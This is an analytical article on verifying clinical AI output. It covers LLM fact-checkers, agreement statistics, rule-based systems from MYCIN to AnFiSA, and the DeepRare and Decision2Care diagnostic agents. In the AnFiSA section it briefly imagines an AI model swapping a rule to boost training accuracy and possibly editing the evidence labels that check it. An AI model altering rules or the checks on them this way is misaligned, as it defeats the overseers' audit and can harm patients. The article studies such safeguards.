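On the benchmark, a simpler method called self-refine, in which a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it, raised GPT-4o's score by 2.9 points, compared with 1.1 for fact-checking. GPT-4o also did the grading, so the scores may partly reflect its own preferences. Self-refine doesn't link each fact to a source, which is the main reason to prefer fact-checking if someone intends to verify the answer. Those links still need checking, because when Vladika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick the guideline passage that best matched each fact, its first choice was correct in 75% of cases, and the correct passage was among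 its top three in 91.9%.

### Correct judgements without a supporting passage

A program can also be limited to reporting whether evidence supports an answer. Before combining trials, reviewers assess each trial's risk of bias by answering set questions about topics such as randomisation and missing data. Liang and colleagues, at the US National Institutes of Health, had GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 answer these questions for 97 trials and explain each answer. A word-matching search then found up to five passages from the trial report, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported the answer and its explanation.

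With answers grouped into two categories, the abstract reports that the models were 90% to 98% accurate when compared with human reviewers, though the detailed results go as low as 78% for questions about how researchers measured outcomes. But the judge found support for only 60% to 65% of the answers. On the overall risk of bias, GPT-5 matched the reviewers every time under the two-category measure, and the judge found support for about 63% of its conclusions.

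Liang and colleagues call the unsupported answers hallucinations, which is too strong. The judge saw only five short passages from the report, and support rose steadily as the number of passages increased from one to three to five. Some of the missing evidence was therefore probably elsewhere in the report, as Liang and colleagues partly acknowledge. Many risk-of-bias answers are also inferences from what a report says or leaves out, which a reviewer could draw without being able to quote a supporting sentence.

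The unsupported rate also depends on the judge. When GPT-3.5 judged the same answers, it found less support for most topics and labeled many more answers "out of scope". Because the rate depends on the search and the judge as well as the text, rates from different checkers aren't comparable.

Still, the measure contains some signal. When the researchers set GPT-5 to reason as little as possible while writing its answers, support fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and accuracy from 89.5% to 77.7%, with no comparable change in the search scores. The main result is also plausible: a model can give the right answer without a nearby passage that a reader could use to confirm it, and an auditor who measures only accuracy would not notice that the passage was missing.

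### Why agreement with clinicians is an imperfect yardstick

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling about 13,000 statements from the records of intensive care patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the standard, with further doctors settling three-way splits. For summaries written by an LLM, the results were:

| Unit checked | Two clinicians agree with each other | VeriFact agrees with the standard |
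|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability to check facts against a record. Their abstract compares the 92.7% with the 88.5%, but these figures are for different units. *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*, in Open Source For You, gives 93.2% for the version that *NEJM AI* published in December 2025, again next to 88.5%.

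Even within one row the comparison favours the software. VeriFact's labels are compared with a majority verdict, which removes many individual slips, while each clinician's labels are compared with those of another fallible clinician. Suppose that two clinicians each choose the right one of two labels 94% of the time and err independently. They will agree with each other in

0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.887

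or 88.7% of cases. The 88.5% for single facts is therefore what one would expect from clinicians who are right about 94% of the time, which is better than VeriFact's 88.8%. The same calculation for whole sentences puts clinicians at about 92%, level with VeriFact.

High agreement is also easy to reach when nearly every fact is supported. Chung and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement score (Gwet's AC1) of 0.88 for single facts, almost the same as the raw agreement rate. The two can be that close only if at least about nine in ten of the clinicians' labels were "supported". A program that approved every fact would then have matched those labels about as often as VeriFact did, without catching any errors.

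The clinicians disagreed most about unsupported statements, which are the ones a checker is meant to find. Among individual facts that at least one of the three had labelled "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34.0% of the time. When three people split two to one, one pair in three agrees, so this rate means that all three hardly ever agreed that a fact lacked support. The rate is low partly because it leaves out every fact that all three approved. Even so, the clinicians' labels are a weaker standard for unsupported statements than for supported ones. Partial support is one likely reason. According to *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), which describes the dataset, clinicians had to label partly supported statements "not supported", and people can reasonably differ on when support is complete.

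The raters of atomic fact-checking had similar trouble. On the test questions, all four doctors agreed on 85% of the verdicts, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.16. Vladika and colleagues attribute the low score to the rarity of wrong verdicts, which does lower such scores. The low score also means that the doctors seldom agreed on which verdicts were wrong.

In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) report high agreement even though the AI model did little checking. They invented a patient who takes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can seriously harm an unborn child, and thinks she may be pregnant. GPT-4o wrote advice for her and then, in 42 seconds, checked its own answer without being given a source. It identified 13 claims and rated them all true. Three pharmacists, who took 18 minutes on average, rated three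 of 16 claims only "mostly true". The reported agreement was 86%.

The advice contradicted itself on the most urgent point, which was when the patient should stop the drug. One part had her stop after a positive pregnancy test, and another had her stop immediately, as the pharmacists wanted. GPT-4o did not detect the contradiction even when asked to look for inconsistencies.

GPT-4o also judged 20 separate statements about drugs, such as what they treat and who should avoid them, and agreed with the pharmacists on all 20. An LLM can recognise many well-known facts from memory. But it cannot confirm from memory that a given page of a guideline contains a given sentence, so a judge that checks citations has to read the source, as SourceCheckup's did.

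Separate rates for the errors caught and the false alarms raised are more useful than overall agreement.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a program checks 1,000 statements, 100 of which are unsupported. It catches 90% of the unsupported statements and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Supported | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

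One alarm in three is false (45 of 135), so a clinician who investigates them all will often find nothing wrong and may start to ignore them. Of the 865 statements that pass, 10 (1.2%) are unsupported, compared with 10% of all statements before the check.

Those rates are optimistic, however. In the tumour-board cases, atomic fact-checking caught 46% of the wrong facts and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. At these rates, the same 1,000 statements would produce 46 true alarms and nine false ones, and 54 of the 945 statements that passed (5.7%) would be unsupported. This second checker would be more pleasant to use because its alarms are usually right, but a pass from it is much weaker evidence that a statement is supported. Clinicians see a checker's alarms but not its misses, so they can't easily tell from using it how much it misses.

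A reader who knew these figures could allow for them, but a label such as "checked" doesn't include them. A careful clinician who might otherwise open the source for an important dose may skip it after seeing the label, and any remaining error then reaches the patient. Clinicians do seem to respond to how evidence is presented. Vladika and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which clinicians trusted recommendations more when they came as single facts linked to guidelines. Liang and colleagues propose that experts review the flagged claims and give supported ones less oversight. This saves time, but it directs their attention away from the errors the program missed. Also reviewing a small random sample of passed statements would at least show roughly how many of these errors there are.

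The errors these programs miss are also unlikely to be random. An invented drug or a wildly wrong number is easy to flag, but a claim slightly stronger than its source can get past both the program and the reader because the difference is small.

A pass covers only what the program checks. VeriFact doesn't look for omissions, so a summary that leaves out a severe allergy can score 100%. VeriFact also treats the patient's record as true. Clinicians often copy old notes into new ones, and a mistaken diagnosis can stay in earlier notes after someone has corrected it. If a summary repeats that diagnosis, VeriFact may find several notes that support it.

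### When the checker and the writer share errors

The calculation above assumes that the checker catches 90% of the writer's errors. That may not hold when developers use one model for both jobs, as they often do. GPT-4o wrote, checked and corrected the answers in the main tests of atomic fact-checking. GPT-5 judged risk-of-bias answers from itself and two other models, and its own received the most support, by a small margin. In the 2025 version of VeriFact, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the summaries, split them into facts, extracted facts from the patient's notes and judged whether the two matched. If it misread a note in the same way while writing and while extracting, the summary and the evidence would agree but both be wrong. The 2026 release of the dataset includes verdicts from other families of models, so researchers can test for this.

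Suppose that 30 of the 100 unsupported statements come from a misconception that the writer and the checker share, and the checker passes all 30. If it catches 90% of the other 70, it finds 63 and misses 37 in total. The share of unsupported statements among those that pass rises from 1.2% to 4.1% (37 of 892). A developer who had measured the checker on another model's errors could still accurately report a 90% detection rate.

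Repeating the check with the same model doesn't solve the problem. Three checkers that each miss 10% of errors independently would all miss a given error only once in 1,000 times, but three runs of one model would miss the 30 shared errors every time. Vladika and colleagues combined several verdicts from the same model and prompt and found no significant gain, as one would expect if the runs mostly make the same mistakes.

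The checker caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms when it retrieved new passages for each fact instead of reusing those from which GPT-4o had written the answer. If the first search misses a guideline's exception, a checker limited to the same passages cannot find it.

Using a judge from a different developer is a sensible further step, but models trained on much the same medical text may share some misconceptions. If many texts link old age with lower doses of apixaban, two unrelated LLMs could both accept 2.5 mg for the 82-year-old. A few lines of ordinary code that count how many of the label's three criteria the patient meets would avoid that mistake, provided the rule is correct and the software has the right age, weight and creatinine.

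## Systems built from parts that can be inspected

Checking a finished answer means tracing it back to its sources. Developers can also make software easier to follow from input to output by building it from parts that a person can inspect. Researchers tried this in medicine in the 1970s, long before LLMs, and found that a complete list of a program's steps can leave out the reasons for them.

### MYCIN and the reasons its rules left out

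MYCIN was a program from Stanford University that advised doctors on serious bacterial infections. It contained several hundred if-then rules that its developers wrote with infection specialists. The program started from a possible conclusion, looked for rules that could establish it, and prompted the doctor for any facts those rules required. The doctor could ask why the program needed a fact or how it had reached a conclusion, and MYCIN displayed the relevant rules. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

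MYCIN's explanations were faithful by design, because the rules on the screen were the ones that had produced the conclusion.

The weakness appeared when a team member tried to teach with the rules. Clancey, in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), found that the rules recorded what to conclude but not why the conclusion was sound. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that one of the simplest rules had puzzled him as early as 1975. It ruled out tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children under seven because the drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and can stain them permanently, but the rule didn't mention teeth. If a six-year-old has a life-threatening infection and no other drug works, a doctor needs to know that reason to see that stained teeth are the lesser harm and the rule should be broken.

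A rule that paired two antibiotics for serious *Pseudomonas* infections also left out the reason, which is that the drugs work better together. Even the order of a rule's conditions could have an unstated purpose. For example, an author might put a test of age before a question about heavy drinking only so that the program never asks whether a toddler is an alcoholic. Because the rule doesn't include that reason, someone could later swap the two conditions without realizing the order mattered.

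The apixaban rule has the same gap. A program could apply the label's two-of-three rule correctly and list the age, weight and creatinine it used, but a reader still could not learn from that list why one criterion is not enough.

Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* shows why such programs could describe their steps but not justify them. They produced explanations by translating their code, or a trace of the steps they had run, into English. The code did not contain the reasons for those steps, because programmers need the reasons only while writing it. Swartout's solution, described in full in *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983), was a system that wrote the medical program itself and recorded how it derived each step. It started from medical facts and general methods. One fact was that high blood calcium and the heart drug digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more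 likely. One method was to lower the dose when a finding makes the drug's harms more likely. XPLAIN combined the two into a step that checks calcium and reduces the dose, and it stored the derivation. If a doctor asked why the program needed the calcium level, XPLAIN could answer from that record. Swartout developed XPLAIN from the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an earlier program for adjusting digitalis doses.

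XPLAIN came closer than MYCIN to justifying its rules, but someone still had to supply correct facts and methods. An error in the facts would have produced a bad rule with a tidy derivation. Clancey later took a modest view of such records, calling them "post-hoc design rationales". They help people understand why someone wrote a rule and how to improve it, but they do not prove that the rule is correct.

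### Rules that declare their evidence

A person's genome differs from the reference genome in millions of places, and a laboratory looking for the cause of a rare disease has to find the few differences (variants) that matter. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes how AnFiSA, an open-source platform, finds them with rules that also state what kind of evidence they use.

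The input is a record for each variant, with facts from outside databases and prediction programs. Experts write the rules in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The software tests each variant against the rules in order, and the first rule whose condition is true decides whether to keep or exclude it. One rule removes variants that are too common to cause a rare disease:

if gnomAD_AF > 0.01, exclude the variant

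Here gnomAD_AF is the variant's frequency in gnomAD, a large population database. The rule's author declares, in labels above the rule, that it uses evidence from population genetics about a single variant. The software has a dictionary that classifies more than 100 kinds of fact by purpose, field, scale and method. Before processing any variants, the software compares the labels with the dictionary and reports mismatches.

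The check catches a real type of mistake. Suppose an author writes a rule that excludes variants with a pLI below 0.9 and declares that it uses human genetics evidence about a single variant. A gene's pLI estimates how badly people tolerate losing one working copy of it. The check gives this result:

| Label | Declared by the author | Dictionary entry for pLI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Evidence | Evidence | Pass |
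| Field | Human genetics | Population genetics | Fail |
| Scale | Single variant | Whole gene | Fail |

A score for the whole gene cannot show whether this variant damages it, so the rule's author has to rethink either the rule or the labels. The same check works on rules from an AI model. Bouzinier and colleagues imagine a model that drops a rule based on variants recorded as disease-causing in patients and instead uses one based on a computer prediction of damage, because the change improves accuracy on its training data. The new rule would fail the check on field, scale and method. The check no longer protects against such changes if the model can also edit the labels.

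AnFiSA records every test it applies to a variant. In a demonstration on a benchmark genome, a 21-step rule set reduced about 5.6 million variants to 55. For one of the 55, in the gene OBSCN, the log lists each condition that was false and then the one that was true: the person had a different variant in each copy of the gene. An auditor can follow every step of the decision without asking the software for an explanation.

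But the check is weak, because a rule passes if at least one fact in it matches each declared label. Someone could extend the gnomAD rule to exclude any variant whose gene is mainly active outside the brain, without changing the rule's labels. The frequency would still match every label, so the software would not flag the new condition, even though it concerns a different field and a whole gene. Bouzinier and colleagues chose this standard because many legitimate rules mix kinds of evidence, and a stricter check would raise too many false alarms.

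The check also does not test whether a rule is medically right. A frequency limit of 10% would pass as easily as 1%. A rule with a misspelled category would also pass, even though it would never match any variant. The dictionary also depends on expert judgement, and the paper classifies the method behind gnomAD frequencies as experimental in one place and statistical in another. Checks that forbid a type of evidence, such as a patient's postcode or insurance, do not exist yet. No one has tested whether the labels reduce errors or make audits faster.

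AnFiSA's log contains the facts that it imports but not how they were produced, such as how an outside program predicted that a variant is damaging. The labels identify the kind of evidence but don't give the reason for the 1% limit. A geneticist may have written down the reason when proposing the rule, but the software doesn't check it, so AnFiSA only partly closes the gap that Clancey found.

### DeepRare and its 95.4%

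Hand-written rules are hard to extend to thousands of diseases. DeepRare, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and several hospitals, uses an LLM to combine the work of specialised programs. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes its design.

The user gives DeepRare a description of the patient, a list of standard terms for signs and symptoms, genetic data, or some combination. Separate agents, each with its own tools, then handle parts of the task. One converts the description into standard terms. Others search the medical literature and the web, look for similar past cases, run existing diagnostic programs and rank the patient's genetic variants. The system has more than 40 tools.

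A central LLM, called the host, directs the agents and stores what they return in a memory bank. It writes a provisional list of diagnoses, searches for more information on each, and reconsiders the list. If it rejects every diagnosis, it collects more evidence and tries again. It outputs a ranked list of diseases with a written argument and references for each.

This design improved accuracy. Given only signs and symptoms, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 57.2% of cases on average, compared with 33.4% for the next best method, an LLM alone. With GPT-4o as the host, the rate on five public datasets rose from 26.1% for the model alone to 54.7% for the full system.

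To test the references, Zhao and colleagues drew 180 cases at random from DeepRare's results. Three physicians from a group of ten rare-disease specialists reviewed each case. They saw the patient's information, DeepRare's diagnoses and the references, and judged whether each reference was reliable and directly relevant to the final diagnosis. On average, they accepted 95.4% of the references.

*An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (*Nature*, 2026) reports in its abstract 95.4% agreement on DeepRare's reasoning chains, "confirming their validity and traceability". This overstates what was measured, because the physicians rated references, not the steps of the argument. Ahmed and colleagues, who compare DeepRare with their own HEG-TKG, more accurately describe the figure as a score for references.

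A reference can be relevant without supporting the sentence that cites it or showing that the diagnosis is right. A good review of the wrong disease, for example, is still relevant to that diagnosis. The physicians probably accepted many references of this kind. In the wider tests without genetic data, DeepRare's first choice was wrong in more than four cases in ten. If the 180 cases were similar, the average could reach 95.4% only if the physicians accepted most of the references for wrong diagnoses. However, Zhao and colleagues attribute some rejections to wrong diagnoses that led DeepRare to cite papers unrelated to the true disease, so the physicians may not have applied the definition consistently.

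Some of the other rejected references had web addresses that did not exist. This is surprising for a system with its own search agents, and suggests that the host sometimes wrote an address when the agents had not supplied one. A short program that compared each cited address with the memory bank would catch these errors.

A separate analysis of failures is more informative about where inspection stops. Three specialists classified 200 cases in which the correct disease was missing from DeepRare's top five:

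| Main fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Gave findings the wrong weight | 82 |
| Chose a disease that closely resembles the correct one | 77 |
| Chose a different disease with a related cause | 31 |
| Got a fact wrong | 5 |
| Misused retrieved evidence | 5 |

In the largest group, the logic was sound and the facts were right, but the host gave too much weight to a common finding, such as a positive antibody test, and too little to a distinctive one, such as a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase. A person who checked every fact and source would have found a fault in only about 10 of the 200 cases. The host weighs the findings internally, with no written rule, and a reader sees only its account of how it did so, which may not be faithful.

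### Decision2Care

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of DeepRare in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*. They say that linking an argument to sources does not establish how each of the patient's findings affected the decision. Their own system, Decision2Care, is designed for emergency departments and intensive care. It produces no written argument and divides the work between a decision model and a controller.

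The decision model receives the patient's record so far, *s*, and a question, *q*, with a fixed set of *K* options. It returns a probability for each option:

*p*ₖ = P(option *k* | *s*, *q*), with *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ₌ᴷ = 1

The model also answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether to order a particular blood test now, by returning the probability that the answer is yes. The controller, which is ordinary code, carries out the most probable action and orders a test if the probability of yes is at least 0.5. It then adds the result to the record and sends the model the next question. When "final diagnosis" becomes the most probable action, the model chooses a code from the standard US list of diagnoses, moving from broad chapters to specific codes.

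The log contains each question, the record at that moment, every probability, the rule the controller applied and the result. In one case, a patient had abdominal pain shortly after gallbladder removal. The history listed cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder) as the reason for the operation, and the model at first gave it a probability of 0.89, although the organ was gone. The true cause was a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. Its probability was 0.05 at the start, 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can see the early mistake and the result that corrected it in the log.

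#### Accuracy and speed

Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on 546 past emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. They compared it with MIRA-v2, an agent in which an LLM writes out its reasoning and its orders:

| System | Correct diagnoses | Median time per patient | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 2.2 seconds | $0.002 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 92.7 seconds | $0.04 |
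| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92.4 seconds | $0.13 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100.1 seconds | $0.15 |

Decision2Care was far faster and cheaper than the best LLM agent, but the agent would have diagnosed about 28 more of the 546 patients correctly. More than half of that gap came from cholecystitis, which Decision2Care often coded as gallstones without inflammation. A different decision model with the same controller did better on that disease, so the gap may not be inherent in the design.

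The comparison wasn't perfectly even. Decision2Care received the recorded history directly, and for 164 patients this included some details of what had happened in the emergency department. MIRA-v2 got its history from a simulated patient told to limit such details. This probably made little difference, since Decision2Care did about as well on patients whose history didn't include them.

The speed matters for auditing, because a reviewer can remove a result and ask again within seconds.

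#### Removing a result

Lipase and amylase are enzymes that leak into the blood when the pancreas is inflamed. Among the 37 patients with pancreatitis whose charts contained tests for these enzymes, removing the test results lowered accuracy by 54.1 percentage points, a net loss of 20 correct diagnoses. Removing any other single source, such as the scans or the physical examination, did not change accuracy for these patients.

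This is much better evidence of influence than a written explanation, and it agrees with the guideline Bao and colleagues used, which bases the diagnosis on laboratory tests. But the researchers removed only one source at a time, which can miss the influence of sources that duplicate each other. Doctors can also sometimes diagnose pancreatitis from typical pain and a scan. A fall this large may therefore mean either that the model used the enzymes properly or that it depended on them too heavily, and a clinician has to judge which.

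Across all 12 diseases, removing the CT reports lowered accuracy by 24.4 points among patients who had them, and removing ultrasound reports lowered it by 16.4. Removing routine blood tests, the examination or the vital signs changed it by 1.3 points or less.

#### Four confident errors

After each diagnosis, the decision model gave a probability that the diagnosis was right. Bao and colleagues set a threshold of 0.70, so that Decision2Care would keep about half the cases and send the rest to a clinician. It kept 269 and diagnosed 265 of them correctly. The other four were high-confidence errors, all involving the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas.

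In each of the four cases, confidence rose after a single imaging report, from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85. When the researchers removed that type of scan and repeated the diagnosis, three of the four diagnoses became correct. In the fourth case, an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the software chose that diagnosis although the patient had pancreatitis. The software had never ordered the enzyme tests. Adding the lipase result from the hospital's records did not change the diagnosis, but it lowered confidence to 0.62, which would have sent the case to a clinician.

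In one of the three corrected cases, the software's original answer was arguably not an error. The patient had a scan the day after gallbladder surgery, and the report described bleeding in the abdomen. Decision2Care chose the bleeding as its diagnosis, but the hospital had recorded the cholecystitis that led to the operation. Removing the scan made the software's answer match the hospital's record by hiding a real complication. An auditor who counted every such match as a correction would misjudge this case.

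#### Where inspection stops

The decision model itself is opaque. Bao and colleagues mainly used Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities and no text. A reviewer can see that a chest scan raised the probability of an embolism from 0.45 to 0.96, but not how Jev arrived at either number. Re-running Jev with parts of the report removed would show which words mattered, but not why it gave them that weight. Two models that a hospital can run on its own computers were similarly accurate (85.9% and 87.2%). With these, the hospital would not depend on a vendor, but their calculations are no easier to interpret.

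Jev also sometimes returns different probabilities for the same input. When Bao and colleagues repeated treatment questions unchanged, 73 of 3,875 positive decisions (1.9%) fell below the 0.5 threshold. Chance variation of this size cannot explain a 54-point fall across 37 patients. But an auditor who removes one result from one patient's record and sees an order disappear should repeat the original question several times before concluding that the removal was responsible.

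The most readable part of the log, the changing list of likely diseases, can also mislead reviewers. The list, which shows embolism rising from 0.05 to 0.96, comes from a separate question that did not affect what the controller did. At the end of the work-up, the correct disease topped the list in 93.3% of runs, yet the final diagnosis was correct in only 86.5%. In at least 6.8% of runs, then, the list had the right disease first, but the software chose a code that did not match it, and a reviewer who read only the list would miss the error.

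Decision2Care's model chooses tests and drugs from fixed menus, so it cannot invent them, but it also cannot choose any that the developers left out. The menus can make errors easier to trace. For a patient with appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, the log records that an allergy check rejected two related drugs in turn before the controller accepted a third combination.

Bao and colleagues list further limits. The study used past records, and the diagnostic test came from one hospital. Another hospital would have to set its own confidence threshold, because nobody has shown that a stated confidence of 0.70 would mean a 70% chance of being right at that hospital. The software reads the radiologist's report, not the scan, so any mistake in the report's wording carries over.

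### Do inspectable parts make an inspectable whole?

With AnFiSA's logs, a person who can inspect every part of the system can inspect the whole system, because fixed rules connect the parts and each result passes unchanged to the next step. This is often not true when an LLM connects the parts.

A system for the 82-year-old patient who needs apixaban might have three parts. A search program retrieves the correct section of the drug label. A calculator finds that the patient meets one of the three criteria and returns 5 mg. An LLM then reads both results and writes the answer, but it has learned to link old age with lower doses, so it writes 2.5 mg. An auditor who tests the search program and the calculator will find nothing wrong with either, because the error occurs when the LLM combines their results. DeepRare's host also gave findings the wrong weight at this step. In HEG-TKG, every link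 in the graph has a source, but GPT-4.1 writes the answer and can add claims that are not in the graph.

Developers can reduce this problem by giving the LLM less to decide. The software could display the calculator's dose directly, or block any answer that contains a different one. This is practical when a published rule sets the dose, but much harder for a diagnosis. There may be no agreed rule for weighing a positive antibody test against a low enzyme level, which is why developers use an LLM for diagnosis.

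Fixed rules can also give wrong results when they run in the wrong order. Suppose AnFiSA has one rule that excludes variants found in more than 1% of gene copies and a later rule that keeps variants with a high predicted risk of damage. The software excludes a variant with a frequency of 5% and a high predicted risk, but keeps it if someone swaps the rules. Each rule still passes its evidence check, because the rules are checked one at a time. The log would show which rule had fired, but an auditor would need to know the reason for the original order to recognise the mistake. Clancey found the same kind of hidden design knowledge in MYCIN.

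Testing the parts separately does not show how reliable the whole system is, either. If five steps are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right in only 77% of cases (0.95⁵). Real systems can do better when later steps correct earlier ones. In Decision2Care, test results changed the leading disease from wrong to right in about 124 of the 546 cases per run, and from right to wrong in only four. The calculation would therefore be too pessimistic for that system, and only a test of the complete system could show this.

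A complete log may also be too long to use. Decision2Care used an average of 233 questions per patient. The software completed the work-up in two seconds, but reading all the questions would take a reviewer about 39 minutes at ten seconds each. Reviewers will need a summary, and they are likely to miss what its designers leave out.

Bao and colleagues had clinicians review part of the log in a separate test of predictions about which patients would die. For 72 cases, three intensive care clinicians first made their own predictions, then examined the records the software had read, the probabilities behind its choices and its prediction. This review took a median of 1.2 minutes, after 3.4 minutes on their own prediction, so a shortened log can be quick to read for someone who already knows the case.

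Whether it helps them find errors is less clear. The researchers had deliberately included many wrong predictions, and 33 of the 72 about survival to 90 days were wrong. Three clinicians reviewed each prediction, so 99 of the 216 reviews were of wrong predictions. The clinicians rated the software's prediction as less than defensible in only 34 of the 216, so they must have rated a wrong prediction as at least defensible in 65 or more reviews. This isn't necessarily a failure of review, because they did not know what had happened to the patients, and a patient with a good chance of survival can still die. In 20 of the 33 cases, at least two of the three clinicians had made the wrong prediction themselves. But the result does show that a visible record of steps can look reasonable to an expert when the conclusion is wrong.

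A reviewer with little time could sensibly start with the result that changed the probabilities most. In 37% of Decision2Care's diagnostic runs, at least one step raised the probability of the correct disease by 0.20 or more. In 75% of those runs, the largest rise followed a test that guidelines use for the disease, compared with about 30% for a step picked at random. Most runs had no rise this large, probably because the history had already pointed to the correct disease.

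The researchers found the imaging reports behind the four confident errors in this way. But they knew which four cases to examine because the hospital had recorded a final diagnosis for every patient. A doctor treating those patients would not have had the final diagnoses, and the software would have accepted all four of its own without review.

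## Whether clinicians find errors by checking the evidence

A citation helps a clinician catch an error only if the clinician opens the source, notices the problem and acts on it. Even if the clinician never opens the source, the citation may change how much they trust the answer.

### How often clinicians open sources, and how long it takes

Some clinicians say that they check. The emergency physician who spoke to NBC News described usually opening the cited papers. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (Super, Bawa and Asan, 2026) reports interviews with 15 primary care physicians from the United States and the Netherlands. One Dutch doctor had a patient who was plainly very ill, and the doctor did not know why. An LLM suggested a rare disease, and the doctor looked it up in a guidebook and concluded that the suggestion was right. The doctor did check the LLM's answer,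 but against a book the doctor already trusted rather than a source the LLM had supplied. Another doctor liked such tools because they removed the need to search PubMed for articles, and someone who uses a tool to save reading has little reason to open every paper it cites.

Interviews like these can't provide a rate. Super and colleagues recruited most of the American doctors through personal contacts, and a third of all participants had a leading role or special expertise in IT. People also tend to describe their good habits more readily than their lapses.

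Trials have measured whether clinicians consult the software at all, a step that comes before checking its evidence. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial in which about 70% of physicians used an optional chatbot. In another trial, physicians who used a chatbot averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case, which leaves little room for asking it to justify its answers. Neither figure measures how often physicians opened citations. Companies that run these services could count the clicks on each citation, which would be far better evidence than interviews.

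The pharmacists who checked GPT-4o's advice on isotretinoin needed about 1.1 minutes per claim, and the HEG-TKG developers' estimate for checking an LLM's answer works out to 2.5 minutes per claim. At those rates, an answer with ten claims would take 11 to 25 minutes to check in full, so a clinician with a waiting patient can check one or two claims at most.

### What a careful reading catches

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested what happens when clinicians do read the sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a RAG system for skin diseases, and recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer with up to five cited passages. Before giving a final answer, they had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer, whether or not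 they thought that answer was right.

Participants had better conditions for checking than most clinicians have at work. The passages were on the screen with the relevant sentences highlighted, and nobody could skip the rating. The researchers expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or at most about two minutes per question. However, they hid the names of the sources, which clinicians would normally use to judge the sources' quality.

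The published counts are enough to work out how well the physicians' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones across the 736 decisions:

| Physician's rating of the passages | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 522 | 46 |
| None supports the answer | 122 | 46 |
| Total | 644 | 92 |

If a judgment of "no support" counts as flagging an error, the physicians flagged half of the wrong answers and 19% of the right ones. Answers that appeared to have support were wrong 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those that didn't and 12.5% for all answers. Reading the sources was therefore informative, but finding a supportive passage lowered the risk that an answer was wrong by only about a third.

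Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and the figures from Chanda and colleagues imply that the majority saw support for 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers. Individual carelessness probably isn't the main reason these answers appeared supported, because something about the passages must have misled several readers in the same way.

One likely cause is a passage on the right topic that doesn't settle the question. Suppose a question asks how to treat rosacea in a pregnant woman, and the software chooses doxycycline. A passage recommending doxycycline for rosacea looks supportive, but doctors generally avoid the drug in pregnancy. The "at least one" rule also makes a wrong answer more likely to look right, because only one of several passages has to seem supportive. The physicians rated 60.6% of individual passages as supportive, but 80.2% of questions had at least one such passage.

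Chanda and colleagues go too far in arguing that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. A source can itself be wrong or out of date, and an exam's official answer can be disputed. In those cases a physician could rate the passage correctly and still end up with the wrong answer.

#### What the physicians did next

The most striking results concern the decisions in which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right:

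| | At least one passage seemed supportive | None did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when no passage did.

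The experiment can't establish that citations caused this pattern, although Chanda and colleagues write in the abstract that citations "created an important asymmetry". The researchers did not vary the citations, and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was unsure of a diagnosis might have read the passage generously and also been ready to switch, which would produce the same table. The estimate of 34.8% is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge both problems and propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with evidence that is supportive, merely relevant, contradictory or absent.

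Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations and no group that reconsidered the questions without CORA, so the share of the gain that came from the citations is unknown.

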